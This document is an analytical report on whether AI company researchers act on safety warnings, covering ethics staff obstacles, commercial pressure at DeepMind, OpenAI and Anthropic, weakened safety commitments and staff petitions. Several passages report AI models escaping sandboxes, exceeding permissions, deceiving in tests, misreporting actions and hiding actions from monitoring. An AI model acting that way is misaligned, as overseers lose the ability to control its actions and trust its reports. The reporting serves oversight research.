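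Almost all the participants favoured some form of transparency, such as reporting how far AI has automated a company's research. Transparency would demand less of company researchers' employers than a ban, so self-interest could help explain its popularity. But a nonprofit researcher also preferred mandatory reporting to hard limits, and a forecaster at a nonprofit pointed out that the more precisely someone defines a red line, the less closely it matches the danger. Owning company shares can't explain their objections. An outsider who wants company researchers to act may do better by asking them to support disclosure rather than a ban, though nobody in the study actually had to support either.

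### What stops ethics staff inside companies

Some employees want to act on a concern and are employed to do so. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former staff of responsible AI programmes at technology companies. Four of the 25 worked in machine learning without a focus on responsible AI, and gave the view of the colleagues whom ethics staff have to persuade. The companies ranged in size from about 6,000 employees to hundreds of thousands.

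Ethics staff usually found product teams friendly. One interviewee, whom Ali and colleagues call Kate, recalled people saying they were happy to help. But ethics staff often lacked the authority and resources to get their recommendations carried out.

Product launches were one obstacle. The people who released new software held the power inside the companies, so a recommendation that would delay a launch or take too much time might not be adopted. An engineer could agree that a problem mattered but have no time to fix it before the deadline.

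Companies also rewarded results they could measure, and ethics work rarely produced them. Suppose a researcher who receives the evaluator's transcripts has a month to spare. If he makes the coding model 10% faster, he can put that figure in his performance review. If he instead adds a log that the model can't switch off, he can't prove that anything bad would have happened without it.

Frequent reorganisations were the third obstacle. Ethics staff had little formal power, so they relied on personal relationships, which they lost when managers moved people between teams. They also lost track of who knew what. A sympathetic researcher who makes a promise to an outsider may therefore be unable to keep it after the next reorganisation.

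Ali and colleagues explain the pattern as decoupling, a term from research on organisations for a gap between what an organisation formally says and what it does or achieves. Staff may ignore a rule, or they may follow it without achieving its purpose. In the missing-log case, the company could promise to review every outside test result and never open the evaluator's email. It could also hold the review, write a careful report and release the model unchanged. An outsider who asked only whether a review took place would miss this second kind of decoupling.

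Ethics staff whose organisation gives them no authority have to rely on persuasion and diplomacy to bring about change. This makes speaking up a personal risk, particularly for people from marginalised backgrounds. A senior engineer and a junior ethics worker may therefore face very different risks when they raise the same concern at the same company.

Friendly colleagues and growing public awareness made the work easier. One participant was pleasantly surprised that people knew much more about AI's harms than they had five years earlier, which suggests that outside pressure can help insiders even when no outsider contacts them. Ali and colleagues also draw on a theory in which people who want to change an organisation must identify a specific failing and justify a particular solution. An evaluator can supply much of this, for example by telling the researcher which part of the logging system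 fails and proposing a fix that would delay the launch by no more than a week.

A company may not act on good evidence. Ali and colleagues cite a survey of algorithm auditors in which 80% had made at least one recommendation that the audited organisation didn't carry out. The share of recommendations not carried out could be much lower, since an auditor who made 20 and saw 19 adopted would still count towards the 80%.

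### Earlier research and ethics toolkits

*Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2023) summarises two studies of AI ethics work that found similar obstacles. Rakova and colleagues found that incentives worked against efforts to deal with ethical problems early and that organisations lacked structures to hold anyone accountable. Madaio and colleagues found that pressure to release products quickly discouraged data scientists, engineers and product managers from raising possible problems.

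Wong, Madaio and Merrill examined 27 toolkits for AI ethics, such as software for detecting unfair results and instructions for workshops. Most treated ethics as a technical task for individual practitioners. Few explained how to involve people without technical training or how to deal with a manager who says no. A researcher who can't get permission to fix the missing log wouldn't gain much from a better tool for detecting it.

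Wong, Madaio and Merrill studied the contents of AI ethics toolkits and recommend that toolkits treat ethics as a problem for collective action. This fits the theory that people are more willing to act when they know their colleagues agree, but the researchers didn't test whether a more collective toolkit would change anything.

### Speed and competition

*Beyond the Algorithm* (Malone-Gawu, 2025), a doctoral dissertation on AI bias, also reports pressure to move quickly. Malone-Gawu interviewed nine practitioners who design, develop or govern AI systems and compared their accounts with documents and published cases. Participants described organisations that put speed and efficiency before ethical reflection and did little to enforce their own standards. By their accounts, they had to justify work on fairness while deadlines, budgets and performance targets discouraged it, and good intentions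 weakened over the course of a project.

Many of these practitioners thought binding rules would help. They saw regulation such as the European Union's AI Act as a safeguard that would replace each company's own definition of fairness with a common standard. Their view differs from that of the company researchers who doubted the value of red lines. The two studies asked about different problems, and a rule about biased results may be easier to write than one about AI systems that improve themselves. But an employee who wants to act on a concern may also value a legal requirement because she can cite it to her manager instead of having to win the argument on her own.

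A sample of nine people is too small to show how common an obstacle is, though it can reveal that one exists. The dissertation draws its examples from health care, criminal justice, employment and education, and doesn't compare companies with universities.

Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, argues that competition between companies can weaken ethical oversight even where it formally exists. He calls this ethics suppression. A review team may keep its name and published principles but lose the power to stop a release, the time to examine a model properly or a clear way to take a disagreement to senior managers. Responsibility may also become split among engineers, lawyers, security staff and others. He distinguishes ethics suppression from ethics washing, in which a company adopts ethical language mainly to look responsible.

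Frimpong compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using governance documents, public statements and reports about controversies, but did not interview employees. The study can show that public signs of weakened oversight are similar at the four companies, but not how many staff had concerns, whether they believed a particular warning or why they stayed quiet.

It is also weak evidence that competition caused the problem, because all four companies faced intense competition and there was no similar company without it for comparison. Large organisations might lose track of ethical concerns even without competition, as the frequent reorganisations in the study by Ali and colleagues suggest. Frimpong allows that some companies may keep strong oversight under pressure.

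### Whether staff trust reporting channels

An internal reporting channel gives researchers another option when their manager won't act. The AI Whistleblower Initiative is a nonprofit that works to protect AI company employees who raise concerns. It says many of the current and former staff it has spoken to from leading AI companies don't know, understand or trust their employer's channel.

One insider felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedure for reporting a concern. Asking might itself reveal that an employee has one. Another insider expected a report to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A law against dismissing whistleblowers gives little protection to someone whose manager stops inviting him to important meetings. He would find it hard to prove that his report was the reason, and his colleagues would still notice what had happened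 to him.

These accounts can't show how common distrust is. The nonprofit collected them while campaigning for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, and it hasn't said how many people gave each answer. Staff who trusted their employer's channel would have had less reason to talk to the nonprofit. It did hear enough about one company to form a fairly good impression of that company's system.

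AIWI and Coventry University have also designed an anonymous survey that could provide better figures. Any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta can take part. The questions cover which concerns people know about, what discourages them from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and where staff can take them. As of June 2026, AIWI had promised to publish a report but had not posted any results on the survey page.

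The survey's design limits what any results could show about employers. Only company staff can take part, so there will be no academics to compare them with. Participants don't have to name their company, and AIWI says it won't rank companies against one another. AIWI can't fully verify participants' identities, although it plans to ask about details that only insiders should know. It also says on the survey page that it collects no metadata, but then that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. A cautious employee who noticed this might decide not to answer.

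Even mild doubts at each stage can leave very few people willing to report something. In an invented example, 60 of 100 company researchers are seriously concerned about AI. Half of those 60 accept a particular outside warning, half of those who accept it think reporting it would help, and half of that group trust the reporting channel. Only seven or eight of the original 100 would use it. A manager who counted reports would conclude that hardly anyone was worried, even though a survey would find that 60% were.

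### From unfair products to catastrophe

Most people who described these obstacles were worried about issues such as bias, privacy and transparency. Launch deadlines and reorganisations should hinder action on warnings about catastrophe in much the same way, because a deadline makes delay difficult whatever the reason for it.

Success is probably harder to measure for catastrophic risks. A company can count how often a hiring system rejects qualified women, change the system and count again, but nobody can count the catastrophes that a three-month delay prevented. The missing log falls between these two cases. The company could aim for no failures in the evaluator's 500 tasks, but a stronger model might still hide its actions in a way the test doesn't detect.

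Company leaders may give more support to work on catastrophic risks than to ethics work. The ethics staff Ali and colleagues studied often lacked support from leaders, whereas the company researchers Field and colleagues interviewed said their leaders encouraged them to think about AI speeding up its own development. That encouragement is only weak evidence that leaders would accept a recommendation that hurt the business, because people often agreed with the ethics staff too, until their advice interfered with a launch.

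A researcher who trains models can also do things that an ethics worker usually can't. If the missing log takes two days to fix, he may be able to fix it without asking a product team for help. He would still depend on other people to postpone a release, which would put him in a position closer to that of the ethics staff.

The samples leave out many of the people whose answers would matter most. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. If the most restricted employees were the least able to talk, the study could understate the obstacles. It could also overstate them, because the researchers told participants they were interested in barriers and challenges, so participants may not have mentioned problems that their managers fixed quickly.

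The AI Impacts surveys reached only people who had recently published, so they missed engineers who don't write papers and researchers whose employers keep their work secret. Field and colleagues counted only five Western developers as leading companies. The one professor from China they interviewed said that companies there were focused on applications, and that people he spoke to online thought an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, was impossible or years away. This is one person's account, and researchers at Chinese companies might describe their own views differently.

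These studies include almost no executives who approve releases. Employees can report that a recommendation was not adopted, but they may not know whether executives doubted the evidence, feared losing customers or never saw the recommendation.

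## What changed as DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic became commercial

Executives rarely take part in surveys, but there is a public record of their decisions. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all began as research-led organisations whose founders took warnings about dangerous AI seriously. Each later came to depend on a parent company or on investors and customers, so comparing its decisions before and after that change is a rough test of the effect of commercial pressure.

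Comparing the laboratories before and after they became commercial is a rough test, because a lot else changed in the same years. Models became far more capable, rivals appeared, and the laboratories grew from dozens of people to thousands. The comparison also mostly shows whether companies act on warnings, since we can't tell from a company's policy what its researchers believe.

### DeepMind under Google

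Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. The next year, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". The founders got Google to promise an ethics board when it bought the company.

| Date | Ownership and funding | Safety commitments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind for a reported £400 million | Google agrees to set up an ethics board |
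| Spring 2021 | Google ends years of talks about giving DeepMind more independence | |
| April 2023 | Google merges DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group | |
| May 2024 | | Google DeepMind publishes its first safety framework |
| April 2025 | | The Financial Times reports tighter rules on publishing research |

Google never published the names of the ethics board's members, so outsiders couldn't send the board a warning or find out whether it had considered one. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had asked for a separate legal structure because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. Google refused. DeepMind had little to bargain with because it couldn't have paid for its researchers or their computers without Google. Its accounts show a loss of £477 million in 2019, and its parent company waived £1.1 billion of its debt.

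According to the Financial Times, Google DeepMind's newer publication rules included a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI. Current and former staff said it had become harder to publish results that made Google's Gemini models look bad. One said the company had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because it might seem hostile. A person close to Google DeepMind told the newspaper that the company doesn't block papers about security flaws. If the staff are right, a researcher there who confirmed an outside evaluator's result might be unable to say so publicly.

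Companies can also have better motives for secrecy. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, point out that some safety research also makes models more capable, so publishing it could help competitors or foreign governments.

Competition explains the timing of the new rules better than Google's ownership does, because Google had owned DeepMind for 11 years before the newspaper reported them. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, rivals could turn DeepMind's published ideas into products that threatened Google's business. This mattered to DeepMind because Google owned it, whereas a university group would have lost no customers if OpenAI had used its ideas.

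DeepMind's commitments also became more detailed under Google. It had no published safety framework when it was independent, and its 2024 framework set out which dangerous capabilities it would test for. A year later, it was slow to follow its own practice of reporting test results. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, DeepMind published no safety report on its flagship model for weeks, and the first version had few details.

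### OpenAI's changes of structure

OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The founders included Sam Altman, now its chief executive, and Elon Musk.

| Date | Ownership and funding | Safety commitments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2015 | Donors pledge $1 billion to the nonprofit | |
| April 2018 | | OpenAI's charter promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to building AGI first, and to help it |
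| March 2019 | The nonprofit creates a company that limits its first investors to 100 times their money | The nonprofit's board keeps control |
| July 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion | |
| January 2023 | Microsoft announces a further multibillion-dollar investment | |
| July 2023 | | OpenAI promises its Superalignment team 20% of its computing power |
| December 2023 | | It publishes its first safety framework |
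| May 2024 | | It closes the Superalignment team |
| April 2025 | | It allows itself to relax safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar ones |
| October 2025 | The business becomes a public benefit corporation, with about 26% belonging to the nonprofit | |

OpenAI said it made the 2019 change because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff, which it couldn't raise as a nonprofit. Ambition could have caused both the commercial dependence and the weaker commitments, which makes the effect of money harder to isolate. People who are determined to build the strongest models will need investors, and they may also be reluctant to stop, whoever pays them.

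As conditions of the April 2025 change, OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, then announce any adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI cited competition rather than revenue, though a company with nothing to sell would have had less reason to care what a rival released.

### The November 2023 board crisis

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board's duty was to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and brought him back. He returned within five days, and most of the board left.

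OpenAI's staff had a financial reason to sign the letter. The investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. Signing was also safe once most people had done it, because the board couldn't dismiss 95% of the company. The staff had solved the coordination problem that Kovařík described, but they did so to restore a chief executive, and no comparable majority at a leading laboratory is known to have acted together to delay a model.

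The board had given the staff no safety warning to accept or reject, and it explained very little about why it dismissed Altman, so the letter doesn't show that employees chose their shares over safety. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the events for OpenAI and concluded that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Even if she is right, most of the people who signed the letter probably didn't know it.

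Employees could also have signed because they admired Altman, feared the company would collapse or didn't want to be the only one on their team who hadn't. Comparing people with large and small shareholdings wouldn't help to separate these motives, because only about 40 people didn't sign, and some of them may have been away.

### Superalignment's share of the computers

OpenAI's Superalignment team was meant to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In July 2023, OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to use over four years. That figure makes the promise easier to judge.

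Fortune reported in 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received that share and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for processors. OpenAI closed the team in May 2024, after less than a year, when both of its leaders resigned. The company said that spreading the remaining members across its research groups would integrate safety work more deeply. That could be true, but OpenAI hasn't published how much computing power the work received before or after the closure.

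The promise was also less generous than it sounded, because it covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, and the company was growing quickly. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power then and 300 a year later, the team's 20 units would have fallen from 20% of the total to less than 7%, even if the team had received all of them immediately.

Revenue is a plausible reason for the broken promise, since the processors the team used couldn't also serve ChatGPT's customers or train the next product. Another plausible reason is that Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, had voted to dismiss Altman during the board crisis. A team whose leader has fallen out with the chief executive may lose resources at any organisation, including a university.

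### Anthropic before it had much to sell

A group of OpenAI researchers left to start Anthropic in 2021 because they thought OpenAI was not developing AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). They quickly raised hundreds of millions of dollars. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* (July 2023) describes staff planning to build a deliberately deceptive version of Claude to see whether standard training would remove the deception. It also reports that the founders believed they had to build some of the most advanced models themselves to make such models safe.

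That belief made Anthropic dependent on investors from the start, but it had more freedom to wait than it has now. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and later wrote that it had chosen to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it. It launched Claude publicly in early 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Waiting nearly a year was a real sacrifice, but the company had hardly any customers to disappoint and no shareholders expecting quarterly results.

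| Date | Ownership and funding | Safety commitments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 | | Anthropic publishes its first Responsible Scaling Policy, with a pledge to pause |
| October 2024 | Revenue for the year is about $0.4 billion | Version 2.0 widens an exception for cases where rivals are less careful |
| May 2025 | Revenue for the year is nearly $4.6 billion | Version 2.2 narrows a security standard |
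| February 2026 | | Version 3.0 drops the pledge to pause |
| June 2026 | Anthropic files confidentially for a stock-market listing | |
| November 2026 | Its shares begin trading | |

*Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) is the source for Anthropic's 2025 revenue. It also reports that this revenue was 12 times the 2024 figure and that the company had an operating loss of $8 billion. The 2024 figure is therefore the 2025 figure divided by 12. Revenue reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

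### The pledge to pause

Anthropic built its first policy from if-then commitments. If a model gained a certain dangerous ability, such as helping people make biological weapons, the company would need stricter safeguards before it went further, and would have to pause if they weren't ready. It described the policy as a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" until it had measures to keep the risk acceptable.

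Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) commits the company to delay in only two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, meaning ones that could fit two years of recent AI progress into one. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no rival is close, it must delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument, it must delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

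Suppose Anthropic and two rivals have highly capable models, and one of the rivals is careless. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to delay in this situation, because it isn't in the lead and not all its rivals are careful. It may still choose to delay, as Anthropic (2026) made clearer in a revision that April.

Anthropic (2026) defended the change by arguing that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Claude passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that it was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because stronger models had come out by the time such studies finished. Anthropic also argued that the US government now put more weight on competitiveness than on safety, and that a company might be unable to meet the strictest standards on its own. It cited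 a report in which the research organisation RAND called its highest level of security "currently not possible".

Its main argument was that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because careless developers would then set the pace. A little arithmetic shows when this would be right. Let a be the risk that Anthropic's own model adds and d the extra risk that arises if Anthropic pauses and less careful companies take its place. Pausing reduces the total risk only if

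d < a

If a is 2 percentage points, a pause makes things worse by one point when d is 3 and better by one point when d is 1. Nobody has measured d, and the company estimating it would lose a great deal of money by pausing. Motivated reasoning could easily skew its estimate, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, expected the move away from hard commitments to upset people. But he wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

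The exception he refers to grew over time. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research institute GovAI, that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended the exception to cases where any developer was on track to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

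Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They disliked the new version at first but came to see it more favourably, because Anthropic hadn't lowered any existing safeguard and they had always doubted that it would pause. They also thought that admitting a constraint was better than leaving in place a promise nobody would follow. But they argued that the pledge had made releasing an unsafe model more damaging to Anthropic's reputation, and that an actual pause would have been a credible signal of danger to everyone else.

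One of their objections also helps to test Anthropic's explanation. The company could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of the most capable models. Neither would have been hard to do or put it far behind its rivals. Competition can explain why Anthropic dropped its most demanding commitment, but not why it didn't add these easier ones.

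### Did revenue cause the weaker commitments?

Some of the timing fits a commercial explanation. Anthropic dropped its pledge after a year in which its revenue grew 12-fold. A week earlier, *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, admitted the company struggled to balance safety with profits. The May 2025 revision excluded attacks by sophisticated insiders from a security standard in the same month that the company first had to meet it. Anthropic called the revision minor.

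But the exception for careless rivals widened in October 2024, when revenue was less than a tenth of what it became the next year. Large sales can't have caused the change, although the need to attract investors could have.

Competition can explain what happened at all three laboratories. In spring 2025, around the time of Google's late safety report and OpenAI's new exception for rivals, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. DeepMind belonged to a listed conglomerate, OpenAI was controlled by a nonprofit and Anthropic was a public benefit corporation. All three were loosening some safety measure at the same time despite these differences, which suggests a common cause. Competition isn't fully separate from commercial incentives, though, because the laboratories were competing partly for customers and investors.

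American politics can't explain the earliest change either, because the October 2024 revision came before Donald Trump was elected again. Political change may well have mattered by 2026, when Anthropic gave it as a reason.

Growth in staff numbers is a poor explanation for why Anthropic did not keep its firm requirements. Anthropic said these requirements had helped make the importance of safeguards clear to a large and growing organisation, so growth should have been a reason to keep them.

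Reassuring evidence about the risks could have justified weaker commitments at any kind of organisation, including a university. Anthropic didn't claim to have such evidence, and said it could no longer rule out some dangers that it once could.

### The listing of 19 November 2026

Anthropic raised more than $107 billion when it went public, including $26 billion in private share sales to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Its seven founders together own about 10% of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offering price, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

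Anthropic's new shareholders can't simply vote for faster releases. The blogger thezvi explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that a single special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, while a trust elects most of the directors. That doesn't mean the arrangement protects safety. A Los Angeles Times columnist, in *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), was concerned by the same arrangement because the public has to trust seven people to do the right thing.

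Contracts may restrict Anthropic more than its shareholders do. It has agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, and it can't cancel most of those commitments. If the payments are spread evenly, that is $45 billion to $64 billion a year. A safety pause that left a quarter of the capacity idle for three months would waste roughly $3 billion to $4 billion. A university group that paused its research would not owe payments on that scale.

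Thezvi reads the prospectus as a sign that Anthropic won't slow down unless the whole industry does, even though Amodei had called for a coordinated slowdown that September. Investors might have preferred a company with fewer scruples. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some would value the shares less because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation.

The listing came nine months after the February policy, so it could have influenced that policy only if executives were already preparing to list. The listing's effect on later commitments isn't visible yet. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a later revision, took effect in July, four months before the shares began trading.

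### What the laboratories published

The safety research that companies publish is another sign of what they favour. Delaney, Guest and Williams collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigned each to one category.

| Category | Papers |
| --- | --- |
| Improving how models learn from human feedback | 31 |
| Interpreting what happens inside a model | 19 |
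| Making models reliable on unusual inputs | 10 |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Tendencies to seek power | 3 |
| Honesty about beliefs and reasoning | 3 |
| Designs that are safe from the start | 2 |
| Removing dangerous abilities | 2 |
| Building small examples of deceptive or otherwise misaligned models | 1 |
| Risks from several AI systems interacting | 0 |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 |

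They then asked whether each kind of research would help a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Learning from human feedback does well on this test because, although researchers developed it as a safety technique, it also makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to offend. It was the largest category, with 39% of the papers.

Delaney and colleagues expected three categories of research to stay neglected without outside money: safe designs, small examples of misaligned models, and interactions between AI systems. These categories had three papers in total. A warning in one of these areas might persuade a company researcher and still lead to little work, because the work would benefit the employer so little.

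Delaney and colleagues' count of company papers can't show what commercialisation changed, because it starts eight years after Google bought DeepMind and about two and a half years after Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, and it has no university papers for comparison. It also excludes unpublished work and gives major and minor papers equal weight. Delaney and colleagues deliberately ignored the values of staff and leaders, so they didn't test whether a company founded because of safety concerns publishes more of the research that companies have little commercial reason to do.

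Newer evidence is patchy. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* compared corporate and academic papers in 2025, but it used different categories, so its results can't show a trend. Anthropic's plans suggest that at least one gap has narrowed. Its February 2026 policy included a goal of recording all its critical AI development work and using AI to search the records for concerning behaviour by people or models. That is close to the control research on which the three companies had published nothing by mid-2024.

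Anthropic has also measured the share of its AI research computing power that goes to safety, which was about 6% during a sample week in July 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. This isn't directly comparable to the 20% OpenAI promised, which was a share of all the computing power it had secured by a certain date. Repeated measurements from several companies would be far more informative than either figure.

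### When OpenAI slowed down

Commercial laboratories do sometimes slow their work for safety. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October, with internet access blocked.

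In the same month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes exceeded its permissions and didn't always report its actions accurately. This closely resembles the case of the missing log, except that OpenAI's own staff found the fault.

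OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026), so customers waited only 17 to 47 days longer, depending on the planned day in October. They also had a strong model to use in the meantime, since OpenAI had begun to roll out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (Ruberry, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, 2026). The delay therefore cost OpenAI much less than holding back a first product would have.

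Commercial motives could explain part of this restraint. Businesses don't want a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so another incident could have brought lawsuits or regulation. Its decisions are therefore good evidence that a commercial laboratory will slow down when a fault is visible and embarrassing, but much weaker evidence that it would do so for a danger customers wouldn't notice.

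OpenAI put off its stock-market listing until 2027. The Los Angeles Times linked the delay to Sam Altman's concern about safety risks. The delay may not have cost the company much money, because it was raising private funding at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

None of these decisions began with an outside warning. The closest thing to one came from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. In a pilot earlier in 2026, they reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it uses in production. METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October.

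## What staff did: petitions, resignations and dismissals

What staff at AI companies have done is better evidence than their stated opinions of how much they would give up over safety. They can lose money or their jobs by resigning or contacting an outside evaluator, but they lose nothing by answering a survey. Most of the known cases come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Few of them began with an outside warning, so they mainly show what researchers who already believe there is a problem can lose by acting.

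### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI could lose equity they had already earned if they refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. Vox reported that month that the agreement required them never to criticise the company and to keep the agreement itself secret.

Vesting normally makes a researcher more independent, because each year he has less to lose by resigning, but OpenAI's terms cancelled that effect. A researcher with $3 million in unvested equity and $5 million in vested equity would usually lose $3 million by resigning. Under OpenAI's terms, he could have lost all $8 million if he resigned and kept the right to criticise the company.

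Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement, although he expected this to forfeit equity that he said made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Nobody can tell how many others signed to keep their equity, because those who signed also promised not to mention the agreement.

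Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by the terms, hadn't known about them, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then reported that his signature was on company documents giving OpenAI that power. Within days, OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises, and Kokotajlo kept his equity. Even if OpenAI never carried out the threat, it could have kept people quiet while it lasted.

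### The "Right to Warn" letter

Less than two weeks later, on 4 June 2024, 13 people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. They added that ordinary whistleblower protection focuses on illegal acts, while many AI risks are not yet regulated. They wanted companies to lift these agreements and let staff raise concerns anonymously (Stars and Stripes, 2024).

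Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had ties to Google DeepMind. Only five were current employees of an AI company. Four of those worked at OpenAI and signed anonymously, while the fifth, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, gave his name. Two former OpenAI employees also signed anonymously.

OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023 and was growing, so the four current employees who signed were at most about 0.5% of its staff. They may have been unusually worried or brave, or may have known the organisers. Their anonymity is more informative than their number, because it suggests that even people willing to sign thought OpenAI might punish them for it.

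### Who signed "Pacing the Frontier"

Two years later, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) drew about a hundred times as many signatures. The petition appeared in July, after OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It warned that automating AI research could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of progress.

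An early copy had 1,171 signatures, and the total later reached 1,386. Of these, 394 came from OpenAI, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three researchers whom the company later dismissed.

Soon after the petition came out, Andrew Trask divided the number of signatures from each of three companies by its headcount on LinkedIn. Thezvi reproduced his figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

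| Company | Signing rate | Signatures | Headcount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

With the later count of 394, OpenAI's rate rises to about 3.8%. Google DeepMind's true rate was probably below 1.9%, because some signers worked elsewhere in Google, including one in its cloud computing business.

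Jasmine Wang, one of the three dismissed researchers, guessed that 8% to 10% of all staff at the leading companies had signed. That would mean the companies employed only about 14,000 to 17,000 people, but the three headcounts in the table already add up to more than 26,000. She could still be about right if she meant only technical staff. The headcounts include salespeople and recruiters, and thezvi thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people.

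The gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's signing rates is far too large to be chance. A signing rate is the share of staff who agree with a petition multiplied by the share of those people who sign. Anthropic's rate could be three times OpenAI's because agreement was three times as common there, because people who agreed were three times as likely to sign, or because of some combination of the two.

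The difference in signing rates probably comes partly from where worried staff choose to work. Jan Leike, who formerly co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, signed as an Anthropic employee. So did Daniel Ziegler, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed "Right to Warn". When worried staff move from one company to the other, they lower the first company's rate and raise the second's, even if neither company has changed anyone's mind.

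Anthropic's staff also had a great deal of money at stake, since the company had already filed confidentially for a stock-market listing. Their high signing rate is evidence against the idea that equity deters staff from every form of action, but equity may still affect whether they take actions that could hurt the company.

### Why signing was cheap

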